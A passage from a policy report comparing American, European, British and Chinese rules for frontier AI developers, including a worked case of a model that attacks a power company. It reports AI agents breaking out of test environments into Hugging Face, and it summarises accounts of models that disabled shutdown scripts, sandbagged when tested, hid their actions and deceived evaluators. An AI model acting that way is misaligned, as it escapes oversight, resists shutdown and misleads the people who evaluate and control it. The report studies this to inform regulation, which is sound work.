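| Who receives the report | The state Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
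| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Several of the duties in California's law apply before a model is released. In its framework, a large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from models that only its own staff use and how it secures unreleased weights. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of the risk from internal use, every three months by default. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must report incidents and publish a shorter report with each new model, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

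For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the leading developers earn many times more. Such a fine is unlikely to affect whether a company releases a valuable model, so the law depends mostly on publicity and on companies' reluctance to break the law.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of developers' compliance from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. California and New York mostly rely on developers to describe their own compliance. An auditor with enough access to a company's systems could discover that the company's description is false. Tam also describes a narrower Connecticut law that deals with internal channels for reporting risks and protects whistleblowers.

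As introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, California's SB 813 would have the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and certification would give a developer a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Developers would then have a financial reason to meet a safety standard without the state having to write one. But developers could choose their certifier, so certifiers might attract customers by being lenient.

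### The dispute over preemption

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Since 2025, the technology industry and the Trump administration have tried to get a single national standard through Congress, executive orders and the courts.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws without creating a new regulator (White House, 2026).

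The administration also pressured individual states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, proposed a bill much like California's, with public safety plans and a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. In February the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had passed the bill without dissent, but the Senate did not pass it. In Colorado, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The state replaced the law in May, before any court ruled, with a version that relies on giving people notice.

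Executive orders alone can't cancel state statutes. The FTC has proposed a legal theory that might get around this, under which a state law gives way where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The theory looks particularly weak against the frontier statutes, because there is hardly any federal scheme for frontier safety that California's law could conflict with, and a developer can easily comply with both that law and a voluntary federal process.

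The best argument for preemption is the cost of complying with many different state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal budget through 2035. More than nine-tenths of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. At a debate covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal data they would need to do it. That conflict is a real problem, but it comes from online child protection and privacy law. The frontier statutes apply to a handful of very rich companies and share most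 of their definitions, so the cost argument is much weaker against them.

Fiefia, a prominent defender of state AI laws, argued at the same debate that states can test different approaches while Congress does nothing. He objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he also said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

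### What Congress might pass

The main bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It grew out of a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act*, which would have preempted certain state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

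The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden's order used. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are most of what the frontier statutes cover. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would instead let states keep laws more protective than the federal one and would override weaker ones. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

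Other proposals would go further, such as the bipartisan bills Tam describes, which include evaluation before deployment and mechanisms to shut down dangerous systems. The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, from a Republican and a Democrat, would do less, setting up standards and tools for evaluating AI. None of these bills is law, and any that haven't passed when a new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse.

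The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and Lau and colleagues expect them to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Passing binding federal minimum standards is harder, because Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats can also block bills that would override state laws.

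### A worked case

Suppose in December 2026 a large Californian developer finds, while testing an unreleased model on its own computers, that the model can plan and carry out a cyberattack on a power company without human help. Nobody has been harmed, and only staff can use the model.

Federal law doesn't require the developer to tell anyone about the test result. If Biden's order had survived and BIS had adopted the regulation it proposed, the developer would have had to include the result in its next quarterly report to Commerce. The developer may ask the NSA whether the model is covered, and may let officials examine it for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. If the developer signed the Accord, it has promised to have its internal team, auditor and board committee deal with the problem. A developer that does none of this breaks no federal statute on AI safety. The Justice Department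 can prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, but a developer doesn't commit that crime by discovering that its model could do it.

Federal officials who learn of the result might still be able to act. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. But officials first need to know about a model, and for that they depend on the developer choosing to tell them or on a leak.

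State law requires a little more. The finding doesn't start SB 53's 15-day reporting clock, because a "critical safety incident" under that law mainly means actual harm, such as a death after a loss of control. But the developer must follow its own published framework, so it violates the law if it promised there to add security for a model with this ability and doesn't. The developer's next summary to the Office of Emergency Services, due within three months by default, should reflect the new risk from internal use. If it releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment at the same time. California also protects safety staff who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger.

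Under SB 53, California's attorney general could sue the developer for up to $1 million per violation, but neither the attorney general nor the Office of Emergency Services can order it to switch the model off. New York's law will apply from January, but its shorter deadline for reporting incidents matters only if there is an incident to report. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois may check whether the developer followed its rules, but that would be long after any decision about this model.

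The model might instead escape its test environment and break into another company's network, causing $20 million of damage but no deaths or injuries. That is far below California's $1 billion threshold, and most of the other triggers require a death or injury. The developer would have to report within 15 days if the model had deceived it to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The incident might not qualify if the model was only following a badly designed instruction. This is a serious gap, because small failures of control are the warnings a regulator would most want.

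### How much the states make up for

The Congressional Research Service lists three ways the voluntary federal process could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem. Biden's order would have closed only part of the gap in the worked case, but a federal official would have received the test result. On this evidence, the critics are right that there is no binding federal minimum standard.

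Others see the system as more substantial. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the June order as voluntary in form but says it builds significant institutional architecture, including the NSA's classified benchmarks. Companies also have reasons to cooperate with a government that buys their products and has shown it can suspend one. California's statute covers much of American frontier AI development because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. It makes a company's safety framework legally binding, at least until the company revises it.

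California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish and explain changes to its framework, but it sets no minimum standard for what the framework must achieve, and companies have already retreated from some of their pledges to pause. The state laws are therefore much better at exposing a careless developer than at stopping one. A developer that writes a weak framework and follows it complies with the main duty in both California and New York.

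Of the criteria for safer governance, American law does best on knowledge of risks and worst on the power to act. The states receive some of the relevant information but can't stop a model. The federal government has shown that it can stop one, but it has no right to the information, and companies provide it on terms the public can't see. State laws don't require California to pass what it learns to the NSA within the few days when a warning about a cyberattack would be most useful.

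## European Union and British rules for frontier developers

The European Union has a binding law for frontier developers and an authority that can enforce it, while the US Congress has passed no such law. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and it applies in all 27 member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on the most capable models through its AI Office. The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, has no comparable law. Most frontier developers outside China are American, so how much European rules reduce catastrophic risk depends mainly on how much they affect companies in California.

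### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act sets separate rules for AI systems, such as a product that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and power many products. The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category for models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the EU adds no revenue test. A start-up with little revenue that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under California's SB 53 but the full set of duties in the EU.

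A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can happen during training. The developer may argue that the model is weaker than expected from its training compute. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a developer gains little by prolonging the dispute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 experts according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

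The rules are weaker for people who modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of that, so whoever does it has no duties under this part of the Act. The original developer must still assess how people might misuse the model.

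### From legal duties to practical steps

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, every developer of a general-purpose model must document its tests of the model and their results, and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though these duties matter more to authors and publishers than to people concerned about catastrophic risk. Developers of open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duty unless the model has systemic risk.

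Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by red-teaming it; assess and reduce the risks from developing, releasing and using it; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks. These duties address misuse by outsiders, theft and loss of control. The Act does little about misuse by governments, because it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

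Phrases such as "adequate cybersecurity protection" leave a lot open. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the duties more definite content. Signing it is voluntary. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, summarise its safety chapter, and Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, quotes several of its measures. For a company that signs, the main steps are:

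1. Before releasing a model, write a safety framework covering four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The framework sorts risks into tiers by capabilities the company can measure, with at least one tier for capabilities that current models lack.
2. Estimate when a model might surpass the highest tier, so that the authorities can prepare.
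3. Set trigger points for lighter evaluations, such as a certain amount of training compute, a new stage of development or wider access for users.
4. Go on developing, releasing or using the model only if its risks are acceptable.
5. Write a report on the model that covers its use in building or overseeing other models, and the company's plans for developing it over the next six months.
6. Report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

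The fourth step could stop a dangerous project, but it is also the easiest to weaken, because the company defines the tiers and is the first to judge what is acceptable. California's law has the same flaw, but in the EU the Commission can require further precautions.

### Who signed the Code, and what refusing costs

By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

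Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Meta is still bound by the AI Act. A company that hasn't signed must show that it meets the same duties by "alternative adequate means" and explain why those means are adequate, and the Commission then assesses the explanation.

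In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the Code, which gives them more predictability and less paperwork. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories can also expect smaller fines.

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the developer's side and find that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel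 or change the fine.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus, which postponed duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in hiring and credit decisions, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* shows. The duties for general-purpose models still began in August 2025, and the Commission gained its powers to enforce them in August 2026, as planned. The delay weakened protection against discrimination and faulty products much more than protection against catastrophe. However, general-purpose models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

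### Enforcement since August 2026

In its explainer *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission called technical talks with developers its first tool of choice and said that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It would use its powers to fine developers and to restrict or withdraw models only where talks weren't enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one to developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also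 received requests. A request isn't a finding that a company broke the law, but a developer that doesn't comply can be fined.

The requests followed a July incident in which OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had admitted similar incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. On 6 November the AI Office therefore asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents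 were doing.

The reporting duty produced reports that the American federal government can't demand. It also showed that such a duty only covers incidents that companies notice. The Commission can check whether developers monitor their agents well enough to notice incidents, and its August questions about monitoring are a first step.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called the October stage of this inquiry an investigation, but in November Virkkunen still described opening investigations as a possible next step for the Commission. Public reports mention no fine for a developer of a general-purpose model so far, and civil society groups were urging EU leaders in late November to back full enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

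### Models trained abroad and models kept inside a company

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market. The duties therefore cover models that OpenAI trains in Texas or DeepSeek trains in Hangzhou, if Europeans can get them.

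Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers models that a company keeps for its own staff. The Act covers an AI system once the developer puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the developer's own use in the EU, but it covers a general-purpose model only once the developer places it on the market. Read literally, the Act would not cover a model that runs on a company's own servers and has not been sold.

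Pistillo's best argument against the literal reading relies on Recital 97. Recitals are explanatory passages at the start of an EU law that guide how courts interpret it. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model usually needs tools, permissions and an interface to do useful work inside a company, and these make it part of a system. Most serious internal use would then trigger the duties.

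The same recital exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The exemption probably applies to a model that only sorts office paperwork, but not to one that helps run a company's commercial chatbot.

The cases that matter most for loss of control lie in between, where developers use AI to build more capable AI. The Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow. He borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law between small, controlled experiments and research aimed at a product. By this analogy, deliberately training a misaligned model to study its behaviour would be exempt, but using a model to improve the training of the company's next commercial model would not. He admits that the distinction is unclear, since a general scientific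 finding can be used in a product, and that the analogy may not hold.

Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act applies only if a system has some link to Europe, such as employees in an EU office who use it or receive its output. A Californian developer could probably avoid the duties by keeping an internal model away from its European staff. Pistillo cites an estimate by the research group METR that in early 2026 internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average.

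A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission will not enforce the rules during testing, but that they will apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This position is easier to apply but less protective, because under it the duties begin after the test has gone wrong. Signatories of the Code have, however, promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Some lawyers think even the official's position goes too far, because they believe the Act covers only models already on the market. The Court of Justice would have to settle the dispute.

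Suppose the Californian developer whose unreleased model can attack a power company without human help intends to sell that model in the EU. The Commission should already know the model exists, because of the two-week notice requirement. If the developer signed the Code, it has also promised to stop unless the risk is acceptable. If the model then broke into a European company's network and did $20 million of damage, the five-day reporting deadline would probably apply, whereas California might not require a report at all. But if the developer keeps the model in California and never plans to sell it in Europe, the Commission may have no right to know about it until it causes damage in Europe.

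### Britain's missing bill

The UK chose not to write a general AI law. The Conservative government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields. That can work for medical devices, which a medicines regulator already checks. No British regulator was responsible for frontier models, so their developers had only voluntary commitments to follow.

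Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to regulate the handful of companies building the most powerful models. After it won, the King's Speech that July repeated the aim, but the government's list of planned bills did not include one on AI. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill in 2025 would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. By June 2025 he was planning a broader bill for a later session, which would also cover the copyright dispute between AI companies and the creative industries. Adding copyright to a short bill about a few developers gave more people a reason to oppose it. Ministers were also seeking American investment, and a law stricter than Washington's might have put it at risk.

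The British government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Such a bill would make up for the lack of a frontier AI bill only if it placed duties on frontier developers that applied before they released a model.

Ministers and regulators do have some powers they could use without a new law, but each was designed for another purpose:

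- The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or set conditions on a takeover that threatens national security, including one in AI. It could keep a British developer out of hostile hands. It doesn't let them control how a company trains or tests its models, and it came too late for Google's purchase of the London developer DeepMind in 2014.
- The Online Safety Act 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, act against services that expose users to illegal content, including some chatbots. It doesn't require a developer to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.
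- The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes hacking a crime, but its main offence requires a person who intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised. Prosecutors would struggle to apply it to an AI agent that broke into a network against its developer's wishes.
- The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make emergency regulations for up to 30 days when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security. They could perhaps use it to have a dangerous system in Britain switched off, but only in an emergency they already knew about.

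None of these laws requires a developer to tell the government what it has found in a model. UK AISI can test frontier models only if developers agree to give it access.

Google DeepMind, an important developer, has its headquarters in London. If its staff there discovered a dangerous ability in a new model, Google would have duties under California's law and, if it planned to sell the model in Europe, under the AI Act. Those laws are the nearest thing to binding frontier rules for a laboratory in London. A British statute could apply directly to DeepMind's work in the UK, so the missing bill matters in practice.

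### What European governance can do about risk created in California

The EU's main lever is access to its market. Virkkunen said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should of course not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Keeping such a model off the European market would make it harder for people in Europe to misuse it, but wouldn't stop the developer from using it internally or selling it to Americans. A thief could still steal the weights from California, and a pathogen made there could still spread to Europe.

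The EU's rules could affect safety outside Europe if developers prefer one safety process to a separate one for each market. When OpenAI evaluates a model to satisfy the AI Office, it also learns about the model it sells in America. Careless compliance could be expensive because fines depend on worldwide turnover rather than European sales. But several of the large American developers had safety frameworks before the Code existed, so it's hard to tell how much the Code has changed what they do.

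Pressure from the United States could persuade the EU to relax its law, which would weaken that law's contribution to the safety of allied states. Bertuzzi reports that in 2025 the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. The administration was trying to limit the most demanding law that applies to frontier developers, most of which are based in the United States. The Omnibus shows that the EU is willing to delay parts of the Act, though it left the rules on frontier models unchanged.

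European law also gives much less support to concentrating compute than the text of the AI Act might suggest, because the Act applies to companies that sell in Europe, wherever their chips are. If Chinese developers had as much compute as American ones and offered their models in the EU, they would have the same duties, though the Commission would probably find it harder to enforce them. OpenAI and Google have a large European business to protect and have signed the Code, whereas the Commission can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded from DeepSeek. That difference in leverage is still an advantage of keeping the frontier in American hands. The UK currently adds little to it, since British law would impose no frontier duties on either country's developers.

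## Chinese rules for AI developers

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first pass a government review. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom have no equivalent. But Chinese officials designed the review mainly to control what chatbots tell people, and most Chinese documents about catastrophic risk are recommendations that a developer can legally ignore.

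### How a chatbot gets permission

China has no general AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, has repeatedly indicated it is drafting AI legislation, but for now most of the rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Since March 2022 the CAC has required companies to file details of recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, such as those that choose items for a news feed. It extended the filing duty to synthetic media in January 2023. In August 2023 it introduced the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which cover chatbots.

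Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, a company whose service could sway public opinion must file its algorithm and pass a security assessment before launch. In practice this covers any general-purpose chatbot open to the public. The process usually works like this:

1. The company tests its model against a national standard for generative AI services. It also prepares documents on its training data, its data annotation and its plan for monitoring the service.
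2. The company applies to the CAC's provincial office, which checks the documents and can test the model itself.
3. The CAC in Beijing decides, and publishes the names of approved services.
4. After launch, the company has to remove illegal output, correct the model and report the problem to the authorities.

The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is formally a recommendation, but companies have little choice but to follow it because officials judge applications against it. It lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or damage to China's image. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copying protected work, seven concern personal rights such as privacy, and two concern whether answers are accurate and reliable.

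The standard grew out of a technical document, published in February 2024, that set pass marks for models. A company had to put at least 1,000 test questions to its model, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of those it was supposed to answer. The questions it was supposed to answer included some about China's political system and history, so a company couldn't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

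A model could pass all of these tests and still be able to break into a power company's network, because none of them checks for that ability. The February 2024 text, though, told companies to pay attention to AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues cite that passage as a precedent for adding tests of dangerous capabilities, which the 2025 standard doesn't require.

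The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A model that only a developer's own staff can use therefore needs no approval, however capable it is.

### Rules added since 2025

Most of the later binding rules protect users. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. These labels help people recognise fakes but don't prevent cyberattacks.

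The rules on human-like chatbots, in force since 15 July 2026, are meant to prevent companion bots from leading users to self-harm or suicide. The CAC's December 2025 draft required a security assessment once a service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, so the duty depended on audience size rather than the model's capabilities. According to Sacks, the companies that pulled their AI agents from app stores were trying to comply as strictly as possible. Binding rules can evidently change what Chinese developers do within weeks, so it matters more that none of them requires a test for dangerous capabilities.

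China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 2026. A new passage covers monitoring and assessing AI risks and overseeing AI security, but it mainly assigns duties to the state and gives developers no specific ones. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for network security failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), similar to California's maximum for a first violation of SB 53.

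The rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, matter more for catastrophic risk. An ordinary company must report a sufficiently serious incident on its network to the provincial CAC office within four hours, and an operator of critical infrastructure must tell its regulator and the police within one hour. California normally allows 15 days. But the Chinese rules require a report only after an incident such as a break-in or a system failure, so they don't cover a worrying test result.

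In September 2025, TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, issued nonbinding guidelines on emergencies involving generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and advise companies to monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically.

China introduced rules on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, after a scare over OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on a user's computer. Chinese companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw early in 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that regulators quickly restricted it in state-owned companies and government agencies. The national computer emergency response centre warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data.

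In May the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. It identifies "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls on developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The policy also says users should keep the final say over decisions. The article, a Reuters report, calls these requirements, but the policy was issued as opinions, a type of document that sets expectations and normally carries no penalties of its own. China is also preparing a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety research group Concordia AI, says it would be the first in the world.

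On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including some for large models, agents and computing clusters, to China's list of controlled exports. 龚 and colleagues report that companies had to register these technologies before exporting them even during the public comment period. The ministry's reason was that the technologies could help someone attack critical infrastructure or evade national defences. The proposal is the closest China has come to a binding rule based on dangerous capabilities. It controls which foreigners receive the technology, but doesn't require developers to test or secure models used in China. It also exempts anything already published as open source.

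| Document | Does it bind a developer? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing and Interim Measures (2022–23) | Yes | Before offering a public service that could sway opinion |
| National standard GB/T 45654 (2025) | Recommended, but officials use it to judge applications | Same |
| Labelling rules (September 2025) | Yes | When a service produces synthetic content |
| Incident reporting rules (November 2025) | Yes | After a serious network incident |
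| AI passage in the Cybersecurity Law (January 2026) | No specific duty | Addressed to the state |
| Policy on agents (May 2026) | No penalties of its own; a mandatory standard is in preparation | When developing or running agents |
| Rules on human-like chatbots (July 2026) | Yes | When offering a companion service |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | No | Advice for all stages, including research |
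| Frontier risk report (September 2026) | No | Advice |
| Party and State Council guidelines (October 2026) | No | Instructions to officials |
| Export registration (October 2026) | Yes | Before sending a listed technology abroad |

### What the autumn documents cover

The documents in the table that deal most directly with catastrophic risk are all non-binding. The most detailed is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which China's foreign ministry describes as a set of recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the previous edition wasn't binding either. They still took it seriously as a preview of technical standards and possibly regulations, because the CAC guided the work and Alibaba, Huawei and leading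 laboratories took part.

TC260 warns that a model pursuing a goal may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script so that they could continue a task. Other models noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of their test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores, which closely resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

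The committee also says AI lets people with little skill launch complex cyberattacks by describing them in ordinary language. It adds that an agent with a legitimate task may decide on its own to attack a system, which could cause widespread damage without warning. The preface raises the possibility that AI will improve itself faster than people can predict or control, and the principles call for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks.

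These are the dangers that Amodei and other American executives describe. But TC260 also calls innovation the first priority, and lists other countries' export controls among the risks to AI safety because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. In a September briefing reported in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (孙, 2026), Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned of "extreme" loss of control after agents at several technology giants attacked real systems. She also accused unnamed countries of using export controls and false test reports on AI models to hold others back. So when Chinese officials write about AI safety, they sometimes mean secure access to the compute that the compute-concentration argument would deny them.

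The frontier risk report with ties to the CAC, also from September, supplements the framework. According to Sacks, the report covers critical infrastructure, including energy, transport and health care, and calls for monitoring and verification as well as evaluations before deployment. It puts no duties on developers.

On 9 October the Communist Party's leadership and the State Council issued guidelines that carry more political weight. They order officials to set up systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, so that AI stays "safe, reliable and controllable". Xi Jinping had called for almost the same systems in April 2025, so the order may partly repeat an unfinished task. Most of the document concerns industrial policy, including AI-enabled phones, humanoid robots and wasteful investment, as The Business Times' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*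 (2026) reports. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* explains that the guidelines leave government agencies to write the standards, decide what companies must do and enforce it. A week later the State Council again called for better assessment of AI risks but announced no new duty for developers.

### The same case in China

Suppose a large Chinese developer discovers, as the Californian one did, that its unreleased model can attack a power company without human help.

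None of the AI rules in the table requires the developer to tell anyone. The Interim Measures don't apply because the public can't use the model, and the incident rules don't apply because no incident has occurred. The framework and the policy on agents would encourage the developer to strengthen its controls. Trial measures from 2023 require an ethics review of some highly autonomous systems, but the review is meant for vetting research projects, and the measures don't require developers to send test results to a security regulator.

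If an AI model found a flaw in its developer's own software products, a 2021 regulation would require the developer to tell the industry ministry within 48 hours. The regulation only encourages reporting flaws in other companies' products. These reports help companies fix software, but they also give the state early knowledge of weaknesses that its hackers could use.

On paper, the Chinese government is about as poorly informed as the American federal government. California is better informed than either, because it should learn of the new risk in the developer's next quarterly summary. The EU would probably know that the model existed if the company planned to sell it in Europe.

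Chinese officials could act more easily once they found out. The CAC can refuse to approve a public service built on the model or order an existing one to suspend operations. It could also call in the company's executives, and few Chinese companies would feel free to ignore its requests. But if the developer applies for approval without mentioning the discovery, the standard tests won't reveal it, and officials may approve the service.

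The model might instead escape and do $20 million of damage to another company's network, far above the reporting threshold of 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The victim would have to report the incident within four hours, or within one hour if it ran critical infrastructure. It's less clear that the developer would have to report it, because the damage happened on somebody else's network. Chinese authorities would still probably hear of the incident much sooner than California's would, if California's heard at all.

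According to Sacks, the Supreme People's Court ruled in September 2026 that companies that make or sell AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property. This gives developers a financial reason to prevent such harm, though liability applies only after someone has suffered it.

Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, said on the Trivium China Podcast that she expects Beijing to close itself off after a major AI incident and not share what happened. She bases this on how China handled COVID-19. In that case, fast reporting inside China would protect other countries only if Chinese officials contained the problem themselves.

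### Does China already have the rules Americans want?

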